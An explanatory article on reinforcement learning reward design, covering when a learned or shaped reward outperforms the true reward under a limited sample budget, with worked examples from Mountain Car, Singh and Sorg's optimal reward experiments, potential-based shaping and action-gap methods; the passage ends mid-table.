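# Reward functions tuned to a learner's sample budget: when a learned reward beats the true reward

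## What does it mean to train a learner on a reward other than the true one?

In reinforcement learning, a program called the learner acts in an environment, receives a number after each action, and adjusts its behaviour to increase the total. The designer chooses the reward function that produces these numbers. The true reward is the one that expresses what the designer wants. A learner that gets only a few trials can end up behaving better, even when judged by the true reward, if it trains on a different reward that is easier to learn from.

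Mountain Car, a standard test problem that Andrew Moore introduced in his 1990 doctoral thesis, is an example. A car in a valley has to reach the top of the right-hand hill, but its engine is too weak to climb the slope directly, so it must first back up the opposite hill to gather speed. In Gymnasium's *Mountain Car Continuous*, one widely used version, the car earns 100 points at the top and loses a little for every push on the way, but gets no reward for making progress toward the top.

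Suppose there is also a record of a mediocre driver, who reaches the top but wastes effort. A designer could reward the learner at every step for pushing as that driver would. A learner that maximises this reward perfectly will be mediocre too. But after a few attempts, a learner trained on this reward may already be getting up the hill, while one that earns points only at the top is still in the valley. Damiani, Manganini and colleagues (2022), in *Balancing Sample Efficiency and Suboptimality in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, found this pattern in simulation.

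The *true reward* measures the real objective, which here is the points at the top minus the penalty for pushing. The *training reward* is what the learner maximises, which may be the true reward or something else, such as closeness to the mediocre driver. A *tuned reward* is a training reward chosen for a particular learner and number of samples. Every final policy is judged by the true reward, whatever reward the learner trained on. So "the copying reward beats the true reward" means that the learner trained on copying scored higher *on the true reward* than the learner trained on the true reward itself. The raw training scores would be useless for this comparison because the two rewards can have different scales. If the copying reward is minus the squared difference between the learner's push and the driver's, its best possible total is zero, whereas a good run on the true reward earns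 most of the 100 points.

### States, actions and policies

The formal setting is a Markov decision process (MDP), which has a set of states, a set of actions, a rule that gives the probability of each next state, a reward, and a discount factor. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action.

In Mountain Car, the state is the car's position (between −1.2 and 0.6) and velocity (between −0.07 and 0.07). The action is a force between −1 and 1. At each step the velocity changes by 0.0015 × force − 0.0025 × cos(3 × position), and the position then changes by the new velocity. The task is difficult because the engine can add at most 0.0015 to the velocity per step, while the hill at its steepest subtracts 0.0025. The car starts at rest near the bottom, the goal is at position 0.45, and an attempt ends after 999 steps if the car has not reached it. Each step subtracts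 0.1 × force² from the reward.

A *policy* is a rule that assigns an action, or a probability for each action, to every state. One decent policy is "push in whatever direction the car is already moving." Another policy, "never push," scores exactly zero, while pushing at full force for the whole attempt and never reaching the goal scores −99.9. Until the learner first reaches the goal by chance, every push lowers its score, so it can get stuck on never pushing. *Stochastic Policy Gradient Ascent in Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Spaces* (2018) describes local maxima around policies that keep the car stationary, where every small change to the policy lowers the score. In the experiments of *Potential-Based Advice for Stochastic Policy Learning* (2019), learners ended up either at the goal or motionless at the bottom of the valley.

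### How far ahead the learner must look

A learner usually maximises the *discounted return*, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, rather than the plain sum of rewards. Here r₀ is the first reward, r₁ the next, and so on, and the discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1 that gives less weight to each later reward. *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* (2026), a survey of statistical problems in the field, interprets γ as the probability that the process continues after each step. The process then lasts 1/(1 − γ) steps on average, which is called the *effective horizon*. A discount factor of 0.9 gives a horizon of 10 steps, and 0.99 gives 100. A discount factor of 0 gives a horizon of one step, so only the immediate reward counts.

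The choice of discount factor matters a great deal in the valley. If the climb takes 100 steps, a discount factor of 0.99 makes the 100 points at the top worth about 37 at the start, while the discounted penalty for pushing at full force all the way is roughly 6. With a discount factor of 0.9, the 100 points are worth less than 0.003 at the start, and a single full-force push incurs a penalty of 0.1, so the learner would do better to stand still. The true reward therefore works only with a long horizon. The copying reward works even with a discount factor of 0, because it scores each push separately.

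The *Q-function*, Qπ(s, a), is the expected discounted reward from taking action a in state s and following policy π afterwards. It equals the immediate reward plus γ times the average Q-value at the next step, which is called the Bellman equation. When the car is rolling left through the bottom of the valley, a push to the left earns the same immediate reward as a push to the right. The left push moves the car away from the goal, but it also carries the car higher up the opposite slope, which gives it more speed on the way back. With a long enough horizon, the left push therefore has the higher Q-value.

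A policy is *greedy* with respect to a Q-function if it always picks an action with the highest value. The optimal Q-function gives the value of each action when it is followed by the best possible behaviour, and any policy that is greedy with respect to it is optimal. A learner has only an estimate of this function, so its greedy choices can be wrong wherever the errors are large enough to close the gap in value between the best action and another action.

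*Policy-gradient* methods adjust the policy's parameters directly. REINFORCE, which Williams published in 1992, runs the current policy and records the discounted return G that follows each action. *Auditability Is Not One Property* (2026) gives its update as a step along the average of (G − b)∇log π(a | s), where b is a baseline. Actions followed by better-than-usual returns become more probable. With few runs, though, the returns are noisy, and a single adjustment may well move the parameters in the wrong direction.

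With either kind of algorithm, using reinforcement learning to learn a policy from a given reward is called *forward learning*, to distinguish it from learning a reward from a policy.

### From behaviour back to a reward

People can often perform a task that they could not easily describe as a reward function, and driving is the usual example. *Inverse reinforcement learning* (IRL) infers a reward function that would explain an expert's behaviour. A learner can then use the inferred reward in forward learning.

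A more direct route would be to skip the reward and fit a policy to the expert's actions by ordinary supervised learning. Damiani and colleagues point out that this can produce surprisingly poor behaviour, especially when the environment changes. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) adds that a policy that is optimal for the expert may not be optimal for a learner with a different body or different capabilities. A reward describes the aim, so in principle it survives such changes better than a list of actions does. (The copying reward in Mountain Car gives up much of this advantage. It is really imitation in the form of a reward.)

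A reward is *compatible* with the expert if the expert's policy is optimal under it. Compatibility also depends on the discount factor, since the points at the top make climbing worthwhile at a discount factor of 0.99 but not at 0.9.

Many reward functions are compatible with the same behaviour. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) notes that a reward of zero everywhere is compatible with any behaviour, because it makes every policy equally good. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, called this problem "degeneracy", meaning that a large set of reward functions makes the observed policy optimal. Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2025), in *Reward Compatibility*, stress that infinitely many rewards remain feasible however many demonstrations there are.

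Some of these rewards are much more useful than the zero reward. Suppose the recorded driver is perfect, not mediocre. The points at the top are compatible with this driver, and so is a reward for matching the driver's push at every step. Both have the same best policy, but with the matching reward the learner gets feedback on each push immediately, instead of having to connect it with points that arrive a hundred steps later.

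Different assumptions about the expert do not remove the ambiguity either. Some methods assume that the expert maximises reward plus a bonus for entropy, that is, for keeping its actions random. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) shows that, under this assumption, any number can be chosen as the value of each state at each time step before the last, and exactly one reward will then produce those values and make the expert's policy optimal. There are therefore as many possible rewards as ways to choose the values.

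Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) argue in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* that whether this ambiguity matters depends on how the reward will be used. The ambiguity is harmless if every reward that fits the data leads to the same outcome in that application. For example, someone who wants only an optimal policy can use any reward that has the same optimal policies as the true one.

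That argument holds for a learner that finds the optimal policy. A learner with few samples often does not find it, and then the outcome also depends on how hard the reward is to learn from. Two rewards with identical optimal policies, like the two for the perfect driver, can lead such a learner to very different policies, even though the choice between them would not matter with unlimited samples.

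IRL methods have to make that choice, and they usually make it on other grounds. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes *maximum margin*, which goes back to Ng and Russell, as requiring the expert's total reward to exceed that of any alternative policy by a margin. *Maximum entropy* methods choose the most random behaviour that fits the demonstrations. Damiani and colleagues object that both impose a property on the reward regardless of how it will be used. They concede that many IRL algorithms pursue efficient learning indirectly. A wide margin plausibly helps, since small errors are then less likely to make a bad policy look best. But Damiani and colleagues knew of no earlier algorithm that chose its reward by explicitly counting the samples that forward learning would need.

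In a later paper, *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, Lazzati and Metelli (2025) consider a learner that must act in a new environment, where compatible rewards can lead to different policies. They average over a bounded set of compatible rewards and plan with the result. They do choose the reward with its later use in mind, but their criterion is how well behaviour carries over to the new environment and doesn't involve a limit on forward samples.

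### Two budgets of samples

Learning from an expert uses data at two stages. The *demonstration budget*, N, is the number of expert samples available when the reward is inferred. The *sample budget*, M, is the number of environment samples available afterwards, in forward learning. In Mountain Car, the expert samples are recorded steps of the expert's driving, and the environment samples are steps that the learner drives itself. An M of 10,000 covers only about ten attempts that run to the time limit.

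One budget can be large while the other is small. A car maker could log its customers' driving cheaply but still want very few trials in which a half-trained program steers a real car. Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, list clinical trials, online advertising and autonomous systems among the areas where collecting data may be expensive, slow or dangerous. They call a problem "sample-starved" when the complexity of the environment far exceeds the amount of data. Theorists usually fix an acceptable error and ask how many samples guarantee it with high probability; that number is the *sample complexity*. Someone choosing a training reward often faces the reverse problem, in which M is fixed in advance and the error is unknown.

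### Two sources of loss

The final loss is the shortfall, in true reward, between the best possible policy and the policy that the learner ends up with. It splits into two parts:

**final loss = bias of the training reward + estimation error of the learner**

*Bias* is the loss that would remain if the learner optimised the training reward perfectly. *Estimation error* is the further loss from having only M samples. The true reward, with its own discount factor, has no bias. Neither does a reward for copying a perfect driver, but a reward for copying a mediocre one is biased by as much as that driver falls short of the best policy. Compatibility alone is not enough, because the expert's policy is optimal under the zero reward but so is every other policy, and a learner might settle on a bad one. Too few demonstrations can also add bias, since a badly inferred reward may have the wrong best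 policy.

In an invented example, the best policy scores 90 on the true reward and the mediocre driver scores 75.

| Training reward | Samples | Bias | Estimation error | Final loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | few | 0 | 85 | 85 |
| Copy the mediocre driver | few | 15 | 10 | 25 |
| True reward | many | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Copy the mediocre driver | many | 15 | 0 | 15 |

More samples reduce the estimation error but not the bias, so the copying reward does better than the true reward in the first comparison and worse in the second. The *break-even budget* is the number of samples above which the true reward is better to train on.

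The split is just arithmetic, so it holds for any learner, but the estimation error can be negative. A learner that falls short of the best policy for a flawed training reward may happen to stop at a policy that scores higher on the true reward. Further training on the flawed reward then makes the result worse.

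## Why might a limited learner do better with a reward that is not its designer's?

The copying reward for Mountain Car came from a recorded driver. A designer without a recording could still find a better training reward by training the learner on one candidate after another and keeping the one that leads to the highest score on the true reward. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, defined the best reward this way. They were writing about animals, whose brains produce their own reward signals, and they treated evolution as the designer, fitness as the true reward, and the pleasure of eating or exploring as part of the training reward.

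### Choosing a reward by its results

Later papers call this the *optimal reward problem*. Singh, Lewis and colleagues, in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, write it as a formula, which in slightly simplified notation is:

**best reward = arg max over r in R of 𝔼[F(h)], where h ∼ ⟨A(r), e⟩ and e ∼ P**

R is the set of candidate rewards, and e is an environment drawn from a distribution P. A(r) is the learner A when it trains on reward r, and h is its lifetime history in e. F scores h by the true reward, and 𝔼 is the average over environments and chance events.

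The formula depends on the learner's algorithm, exploration and lifetime, so two learners with the same true reward can have different best rewards. The best reward minimizes the sum of bias and estimation error, but F includes everything the learner earns during its lifetime, even while it is still making early mistakes, so fast learning counts for more than it would in a test of the final policy.

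If the true reward is among the candidates, the best candidate by definition does at least as well as the true reward. Experiments are needed to show whether it does noticeably better.

### A penalty for thirst

In the hungry-thirsty experiment of Singh and colleagues, the learner lives for 75,000 steps on a 6 × 6 grid divided into four rooms by walls with gaps. Food is in one randomly chosen corner and water in another, and neither moves during the learner's life. Each meal ends hunger for one step and adds 1 to fitness. Drinking adds nothing to fitness, but a thirsty learner cannot eat, and after a drink thirst returns with probability 0.1 at each step.

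The learner uses Q-learning, which keeps a table of estimated Q-values and corrects one entry after each step:

Q(s, a) ← (1 − α)Q(s, a) + α[r + γ max Q(s′, b)]

Here s′ is the next state, b ranges over the actions available there, and α sets the size of the correction. The learner usually takes the action it estimates to be best but sometimes acts at random. A candidate reward assigns a number to each of the four combinations of hungry or not and thirsty or not. Singh and colleagues tried 3,240 candidates and chose the best learning rate and exploration rate for each from a coarse grid.

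The best candidate reward function gave −0.05 for being hungry and thirsty, −0.01 for hungry but not thirsty, 0.5 for fed and not thirsty, and 1.0 for fed but thirsty. The learner is hungry nearly all the time, so the difference of 0.04 between the first two values matters most, and it acts as a small penalty for being thirsty. Drinking removes this penalty immediately, whereas under the true reward a drink leads to reward only after the learner has crossed the grid and eaten.

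Many candidates beat the true reward, but part of the gain has nothing to do with thirst. A reward of some positive number for eating and zero otherwise did very badly. Singh and colleagues suggest this was because it has no negative values. The Q-values start near zero, so when the reward for being hungry is negative, actions the learner has already tried look worse than untried ones, and it explores. They therefore also tested rewards with any two values, one for being fed and one for being hungry. These make a fairer comparison because they express the same goal and can include a negative value. Every candidate that beat the best two-valued reward had a penalty for thirst, and the results peaked at a penalty of 0.04. Some other rewards kept the learner free of thirst for longer, but it then spent too little time eating.

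### The best reward changes with the length of life

The hungry-thirsty experiment used only one lifetime length, so it cannot show how the best reward depends on the sample budget. In a second experiment, the learner had to open boxes to get food. One version lasted 10,000 steps, and the other lasted 20,000 with no food in the first half. In the longer version, the best reward made the moment of opening a box less unpleasant than the rest of the time the learner spent hungry, so the learner practised on empty boxes and was ready when food appeared. The best rewards for the two versions differed, but so did the food supply, so the lifetime length may not be the cause.

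Singh and colleagues note that lives in the boxes experiment were generally too short for Q-learning to reach the best policy. They argue that a simple reward for fitness would also lead to that policy, given enough time in an environment that does not change.

Sorg (2011) tested this in a doctoral dissertation, *The Optimal Reward Problem*, by solving the problem separately for lifetimes of 1,000 to 50,000 steps. The environment is another 6 × 6 grid, with worms worth 0.04 each in one corner and fish worth 1 each in another. To eat worms, the learner only has to find them and stay there. To catch a fish, it must pick up a worm and carry it past the walls to the fish without eating it, then go back for another worm. A Q-learner needs about 12,000 steps to learn to catch fish this way.

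| Length of life (steps) | What the best training reward encourages |
|---|---|
| Below 12,000 | Small reward for worms, nothing for fish |
| 12,000 to 25,000 | High reward for worms, heavy penalty for fish |
| 26,000 and above | High reward for fish, heavy penalty for worms |

In the middle range, the best reward reverses the designer's preference. The learner has time to discover fishing but not to profit from it, so the penalty keeps it away from the fish. Rough arithmetic shows why the switch comes so late. A learner that eats a worm at every step earns 1,040 in 26,000 steps. One that spends the first 12,000 steps learning to fish must earn about 0.074 per step over the remaining 14,000 to catch up.

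For comparison, Sorg trained learners on the true reward plus a constant, choosing the best constant for each length of life. The constant affects exploration but still makes fish worth more than worms. These learners did not switch to fishing until 40,000 steps. Learners trained on the tuned reward scored higher at every length of life, slightly so up to 25,000 steps and by about 450 points from 40,000 onwards.

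A constant gap means that both learners were by then gaining equally from each extra step, and that the one with the tuned reward had built its lead earlier. The tuned reward stayed ahead at every budget Sorg tested, but its lead becomes a smaller share of the total as the learner's lifetime grows. If only the final policies counted, the two rewards would probably do about equally well at the longest lifetimes.

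The switch also came later for learners that acted at random more often, because a random action can make a learner eat the worm it is carrying. A reward tuned to a budget of 26,000 steps for one learner may therefore be wrong for another with the same budget.

### Would a learner without limits gain anything?

In *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010) ask which learners can gain from a reward other than the designer's. They distinguish six types of learner, which they call *agents*, by the reward the agent trains on and by how freely the designer can choose everything else, such as the algorithm, the learning rate and how far ahead the agent plans.

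| | Designer's usual settings | Best settings within the limits | Best settings without limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trains on the true reward | A | B | C |
| Trains on the best available reward | D | E | F |

Moving right or down in the table gives the designer more options, so the best result cannot get worse. The main claim of Sorg and colleagues is that E does strictly better than B in many environments. They also conjecture that the advantage vanishes for an unbounded agent, so that C is as good as F, because such an agent already does as well as possible on the true reward. (The text of the paper names E and F at this point, but its reasoning fits C and F, and Sorg later made the claim for that pair.)

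An unbounded agent would gain nothing from a reward other than its designer's, even when samples are scarce, because it would already make the best possible use of each sample. It would start with probabilities for every environment it might be in, update them after each observation, and weigh the value of finding something out against the reward it would give up to do so. Scarce samples therefore make a different reward useful only to a learner that uses them imperfectly. Every practical learner does, since the full calculation is intractable in general.

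In an experiment from Sorg's dissertation, based on an old computer game, the learner has a single life in a 4 × 4 cave with hidden pits and a monster, the wumpus, that it must shoot with its only arrow. It knows the probability of each possible layout, but it plans as if the average of those layouts were the real cave, so it places no value on gathering information. With the true reward it scored 0.266 per life. With a bonus for visiting places it was still uncertain about, it scored 0.508. The bonus partly made up for the planner's failure to value information, and it took little computation.

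### Three other limits

Sorg and colleagues tested limits on how far the learner can plan ahead, what it can perceive and how finely it can represent values. Finding the best settings is usually intractable, so they compared type A with an approximate type D. Better settings might therefore have achieved part of the gain without a new reward.

The experiment on planning depth used a 3 × 3 grid with three dead-end corridors. A worm sits at the end of one corridor. When the learner eats it, a new one appears at the end of another. The learner sees everything and learns how its actions change the state, but it plans only d steps ahead. If the worm is more than d steps away, all actions look equally good under the true reward, so the learner moves at random.

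The candidate rewards combine a term for eating with a bonus of 1 − 1/c, where c is the number of steps since the learner last took the same action in the same place. The bonus is close to 1 for an action the learner has not taken there for a long time and 0 for one it has just taken, which leads it to search the corridors systematically.

At depth 0 the choice of reward made no difference, because the learner didn't plan. At depth 8 or more its planning always reached the worm, and the true reward was already optimal. Changing the reward helped most at intermediate depths, where the best reward sometimes helped at least as much as two extra steps of planning.

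This limit has little to do with scarce samples. Sorg and colleagues averaged the score over 200,000 steps on a tiny grid, and the dissertation says outright that these experiments ignore the speed of learning. They expect the same pattern, with no benefit at either extreme, for other kinds of limits. That seems plausible for samples, since a learner with none cannot use any reward and one with unlimited samples may not need a different one, but the experiment doesn't test it. (A short horizon can also protect a learner from overfitting to scarce data, which is a separate effect.)

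The second limit was on perception. In the same corridors, the learner could now plan to any depth but could see the worm only when standing on it. It also treated its current observation as the complete state, so it did not remember where it had already looked.

| Learner | Worms eaten per step |
|---|---|
| Unbounded, keeps track of where it has looked | 0.1153 |
| Limited, best training reward | 0.0745 |
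| Random actions | 0.0060 |
| Limited, true reward | 0.0000086 |

With the true reward, the learner did about 700 times worse than random. After it found a worm somewhere, it predicted food there again and kept going back. The best reward weighted the bonus for neglected actions at 0.989 and eating at only 0.147, which was enough to overcome these false predictions.

More samples would not have helped the learner with the true reward. At the measured rate, it eats fewer than two worms in 200,000 steps. Singh and colleagues ran the same task with lives of 10,000 steps and counted 1.1 worms with the true reward, against 409 with the best reward. In some cases, then, the true reward does worse however large the sample budget is.

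The last experiment comes closer to testing a limited sample budget. It uses the acrobot, a simulated two-link arm that hangs from a fixed joint and has a motor only at the elbow. The learner has to swing the tip up to one link's length above the fixed joint, and the true reward is −1 per step. Sorg and colleagues scored each Q-learner by the total number of steps it needed for its first 50 successes, so slow learning counted against it. The learner was also permanently limited because it stored its Q-values on overlapping grids that cut each dimension into k bins, and states in the same bins shared an estimate.

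Each candidate reward was a constant plus a multiple of the tip's height h, which runs from −1 to 1, with the goal at 0.5. The best was about −0.1 + h at every resolution. It reduced the total steps except at k = 2, where the grid was too coarse for the learner to use the height. From many starting values of k, changing the reward helped more than changing k.

This reward might not suit a better learner. Once the tip is above 0.1, each step earns a positive amount, up to almost 0.4 just below the goal. Rewards were not discounted, so a learner that could keep the tip in that range would earn more by never finishing. The reward is useful only if the learner doesn't find this behaviour or the arm physically can't do it.

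### The search costs more than the life it improves

All of these rewards came from a search that ran the learner over and over in simulation. In the hungry-thirsty experiment, the life being improved lasts 75,000 steps, so testing each of the 3,240 candidate rewards on a single life takes 243 million steps. The real search took many times more, because it averaged over several environments and tried several learning rates and exploration rates. Singh and colleagues say they were not concerned with the search's efficiency. Niekum (2010), in *Evolved Intrinsic Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the fixed list of candidates with genetic programming, which repeatedly selects and varies small programs that compute a reward. This search found a somewhat better reward for the hungry-thirsty task, but it also had to test its candidates on whole lives.

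A designer with such a good simulator could train the policy in it for longer. Searching for a reward makes more sense when the result will be used in many environments. If food and water move to other corners, a learned route between them is useless, but a penalty for thirst still helps. Sorg and colleagues have some evidence for this from two other grids, where the learner misjudged what would happen in one area of each. The best rewards included a penalty for visiting places where the learner's predictions had been poor. In the first grid, the learner ate 0.0138 worms per step with the true reward and 0.0896 with the reward found for the second grid. In the second grid, using the reward found for the first raised the rate from 0.0335 to 0.0782.

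The alternative is to improve the reward during the learner's only life. Sorg, Singh and Lewis, in *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent*, start from the fact that a planner turns a reward into behaviour, so the numbers that define the reward also define the policy. A policy-gradient method can then adjust those numbers directly. At each step, their algorithm does the following:

1. It plans d steps ahead with the current training reward, whose adjustable numbers are θ, and obtains a score Q(a) for each action.
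2. It picks an action with probability proportional to exp(τQ(a)), where a larger τ makes the highest-scoring action more likely.
3. It works out how a small change in θ would have changed the probability of that action, tracing the effect back through the planning, and adds the result to a running sum z in which older steps gradually fade.
4. It observes the true reward r and changes θ by α × r × z.

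Without planning, the algorithm is an ordinary policy-gradient method. Sorg and colleagues proved that it converges under certain conditions, typically to a local optimum.

In a version of the corridor task where the worm was never more than six steps away, the algorithm improved learners with shallow planning within 5,000 steps but did not improve a learner that planned six steps ahead. When the learner had a false map that left out the walls between corridors, learning took more than ten times as long, and the learner that ignored the map and didn't plan was the fastest. On the acrobot, planning six steps ahead with an adapted reward beat both the true reward and the version without planning. The algorithm adjusts the reward within one life, but Sorg and colleagues still chose its settings for each planning depth by testing a range of values, so some outer search remained.

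In *Strong Mitigation*, Bratman, Singh and colleagues (2012) ask whether finding a better reward is worth the extra computing time per decision. They use *weak mitigation* for cases where a better reward exists, however long it takes to find, and *strong mitigation* for cases where searching for one is worthwhile even after counting that time. On a small grid, a designer with less than about 0.22 milliseconds per decision got better results by planning less deeply and using the time saved to learn a reward. With more time, planning deeper with the true reward was better. In the board game Othello, learning a reward nearly doubled the computing time at the deepest setting, but it still gave better play for the same total time.

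This is a break-even point in computation. Both kinds of learner on the small grid had the same 20,000 steps in the environment, and each Othello player learned over 30,000 games. Neither result therefore shows that searching for a reward is worthwhile when samples are the scarce resource.

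## Which changes to a reward save samples without changing the best policy?

In Sorg's fishing experiment, the search sometimes selected a reward that led the learner away from the best long-run behaviour, which helped because the learner's life was short. A designer can also look for changes that make a reward easier to learn from without changing the best policy. Such a reward has no bias, so any saving in samples comes from a smaller estimation error.

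Careless additions to a reward can change the best policy. In 1998 Randløv and Alstrøm trained a learner to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal and gave it extra reward for progress. The learner rode in circles because it earned reward when it moved towards the goal and lost none when it moved away.

### Adding a potential

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of extra reward that rules this out. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its *potential*, which can be any guess at how good the state is. Each move from s to s′ then earns the true reward plus

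**F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)**

This is called *potential-based shaping*. Over an attempt of T steps that starts in s₀, the discounted extra rewards add up to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + γᵀ⁻¹[γΦ(s_T) − Φ(s_T₋₁)] = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

Every potential between the first and the last appears twice with opposite signs and cancels. The term γᵀΦ(s_T) is zero if the designer sets the potential of every final state to zero. In a task that never ends, it approaches zero as T grows if the potentials are bounded. That leaves −Φ(s₀), which depends only on where the learner started. Shaping therefore changes every policy's return by the same amount, so their ranking stays the same. Single moves around a loop can still earn extra reward, but looping can't raise a policy's total extra reward.

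A corridor of four states in a row illustrates the cancellation. The learner can move left or right, and moving left in state 1 leaves it in place. Entering state 4 earns 1 and ends the attempt, every other move earns 0, and the discount factor is 0.9. Suppose the designer gives states 1, 2 and 3 potentials of 1, 2 and 3, and the final state a potential of 0. A learner that walks straight from state 1 to the goal has a true return of 0.81, and its discounted extra rewards sum to 0.8 + 0.63 − 2.43 = −1. A learner that goes back to state 1 once on the way has a true return of 0.656, and its discounted extra rewards also sum to −1, so the straight walk is still better by the same margin.

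Ng and colleagues also proved that, apart from multiplying the reward by a positive number, no other change of this kind preserves the best policy in every environment. A designer who knows something about the environment has more options. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) reviews several of them, including a method that gives the learner a bonus for novelty and subtracts all of it before the attempt ends.

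### A reward that needs no foresight

The most informative potential is the *optimal value* V*(s), the discounted reward that the best policy earns from state s. With Φ = V*, the shaped reward for taking action a in state s is, on average, r + γV*(s′) − V*(s). The first two terms average to the action's optimal Q-value, Q*(s, a), so the shaped reward averages Q*(s, a) − V*(s), which is zero for an optimal action and negative for any other.

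In the corridor, V* is 0.81, 0.9 and 1 for the first three states.

| State | Action | True reward | Q* | Q* − V* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | left | 0 | 0.729 | −0.081 |
| 1 | right | 0 | 0.81 | 0 |
| 2 | left | 0 | 0.729 | −0.171 |
| 2 | right | 0 | 0.9 | 0 |
| 3 | left | 0 | 0.81 | −0.19 |
| 3 | right | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Suppose the learner has a discount factor of 0, so only the immediate reward counts. Under the true reward, it has no reason to prefer right to left in states 1 and 2, but under Q* − V* it goes right everywhere. The Q* column works just as well, because subtracting V*(s) changes the reward for both actions in a state by the same amount. So the optimal Q-function, used as a reward with a discount factor of 0, gives the same policy as the true reward at its full horizon. In linear-quadratic control, the method of Damiani and colleagues selected this combination by itself when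 the option was available.

When Q* is the reward, the choice of discount factor is essential. A learner that trains on Q* with a discount factor of 0.9 counts future rewards twice, because Q* already includes them. It would earn 1 by finishing from state 3, which ends the attempt, but about 8.5 by moving between states 2 and 3 forever. With Q* − V* as the reward, the best policy is the same at every discount factor, because optimal actions always earn zero and no action earns more.

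Cheng, Kolobov and Swaminathan (2021), in *Heuristic-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, point out another pitfall. If a learner with a discount factor of 0 maximises only its return from the starting state, it has a reason to get the first move right and no reason to care about the rest. It has to choose well in every state it passes through. In their method, the learner therefore makes attempts of the usual length but trains on a different reward and discount factor:

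**reward: r + (1 − λ)γh(s′)  discount factor: λγ**

Here h is a guess at V*, called a *heuristic*, and λ is a number between 0 and 1. When λ = 1, this is the original task. When λ = 0 and the heuristic is perfect, the reward is on average exactly Q*. For values in between, the learner learns about the future partly from the heuristic and partly from experience.

An imperfect heuristic can leave the best policy unchanged. On a chain of ten states with a discount factor of 0.9, Cheng and colleagues used the values of a policy that moves at random as the heuristic. That policy scores badly, but its values follow the same trend along the chain as V*, and with λ = 0.5 the learner's best policy was still the best one for the original problem. The values of a short-sighted policy, which scored better from the start, led to the wrong policy at the same λ.

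### Where the saving comes from

A learner estimates how good an action is by averaging the returns that follow it, and longer returns are noisier. If every reward carries independent noise of the same size, the variance of the discounted return is 1/(1 − γ²) times the variance of a single reward, where γ is the discount factor. This ratio is 1 when γ is 0, about 5 when γ is 0.9 and about 50 when γ is 0.99. The number of returns needed for a given precision grows in proportion. Longer returns also take more steps to collect. Cheng and colleagues say the sample complexity of long-term credit assignment grows with the square of the horizon or faster.

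Q-learning is also slow with the true reward because information about the goal spreads backwards only about one state per attempt. Suppose a learner in the corridor starts with all its estimates at zero. It moves at random until it first reaches the goal, and then only its estimate for going right in state 3 changes. On the next attempt the estimate for state 2 can change, and so on. With Q* as the reward and a discount factor of 0, the learner needs to try each of the six moves only once.

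Shaping at the original discount factor loses much of this advantage, even when the potential is perfect. Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, compared two Q-learners. One received shaping rewards from a potential Φ. The other received none, but started with its estimate for every action in state s raised by Φ(s). Given the same experiences, the two made identical updates at every step, because the raised starting values add the shaping reward, γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), to the second learner's error term. If the learners choose actions only by the differences between estimates, as most do, they also behave identically. For such learners, shaping is equivalent to choosing different starting values, and a bad choice can slow learning.

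Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, show that even with Φ = V*, learning can be slow if the learner's initial value estimates are badly chosen. Their learner had to cross a 25 by 25 grid. When its estimates started at zero, it found good routes quickly, though its performance took much longer to settle. When they started at 1 or −1, it did not converge within 100,000 steps. Starting at 1 makes every untried action look attractive, so the learner has to try them all, possibly many times. Starting at −1 makes the first action it tries look better than the alternatives, so it keeps repeating that action even if it is wrong. Müller and Kudenko reason that the best starting value is just below zero, where an optimal action turns out better than estimated and a bad one does not. Adding a suitable constant to the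 potential of every non-final state has a similar effect.

### Action gaps and subjective discounts

In *Designing Rewards for Fast Learning*, Sowerby, Zhou and Littman (2022) looked for properties that make one reward faster to learn from than another with the same best policy. They generated about ten million random rewards for a small grid with a goal and a lava pit. The intended policy was the best policy for 5,000 of them, and the speed at which Q-learning found it varied widely among those 5,000.

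One property is the *action gap*, the difference in value between the best and second-best actions in a state. A larger gap leaves more room for errors in the learner's estimates. The other is the *subjective discount*, the lowest discount factor a designer can reach by reducing the original one without changing the reward's best policy at any point along the way. When it is low, the best policy stays the same even if the learner plans over a short horizon. Among the random rewards, those with low subjective discounts reliably led to fast learning.

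A reward needs both a low subjective discount and a large enough action gap. In the four-state corridor, going right is optimal under the true reward at any discount factor above zero, so by this definition the subjective discount can be arbitrarily close to zero. But at a discount factor of 0.1, the action gap in state 1 is only 0.009, which a little noise would hide. Sowerby and colleagues therefore require a gap of at least 0.01.

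The method finds rewards with a *linear program*, a standard kind of optimisation problem that computers solve efficiently. It gives each state feature a reward between −1 and 1 and maximises a margin δ. In every state, the intended action must be better than any other action by at least δ, both at the original discount factor and at a chosen lower one. Without the limits on the rewards, the program could widen every gap by multiplying all the rewards by a large number.

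On the lava grid, the original reward was −0.04 per step, 1 for the goal and −1 for the lava. The linear program changed these to −0.0223, 0.6119 and −1, respectively. Over 100,000 steps, the learner's preferred action was the intended one 88,364 times with the new reward and 83,666 times with the original, so the new reward cut errors by about 29%. In a separate comparison of lower discount factors, which shorten the horizon, the learner did best with an intermediate value rather than the lowest.

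The differences were larger on a chain of 60 states with a discount factor of 0.95:

| Reward on the 60-state chain | Subjective discount | Learning speed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 at the goal, 0 elsewhere | Undefined, gap too small | Slowest of the sparse rewards |
| −1 per step, 1 at the goal | 0.9238 | Faster |
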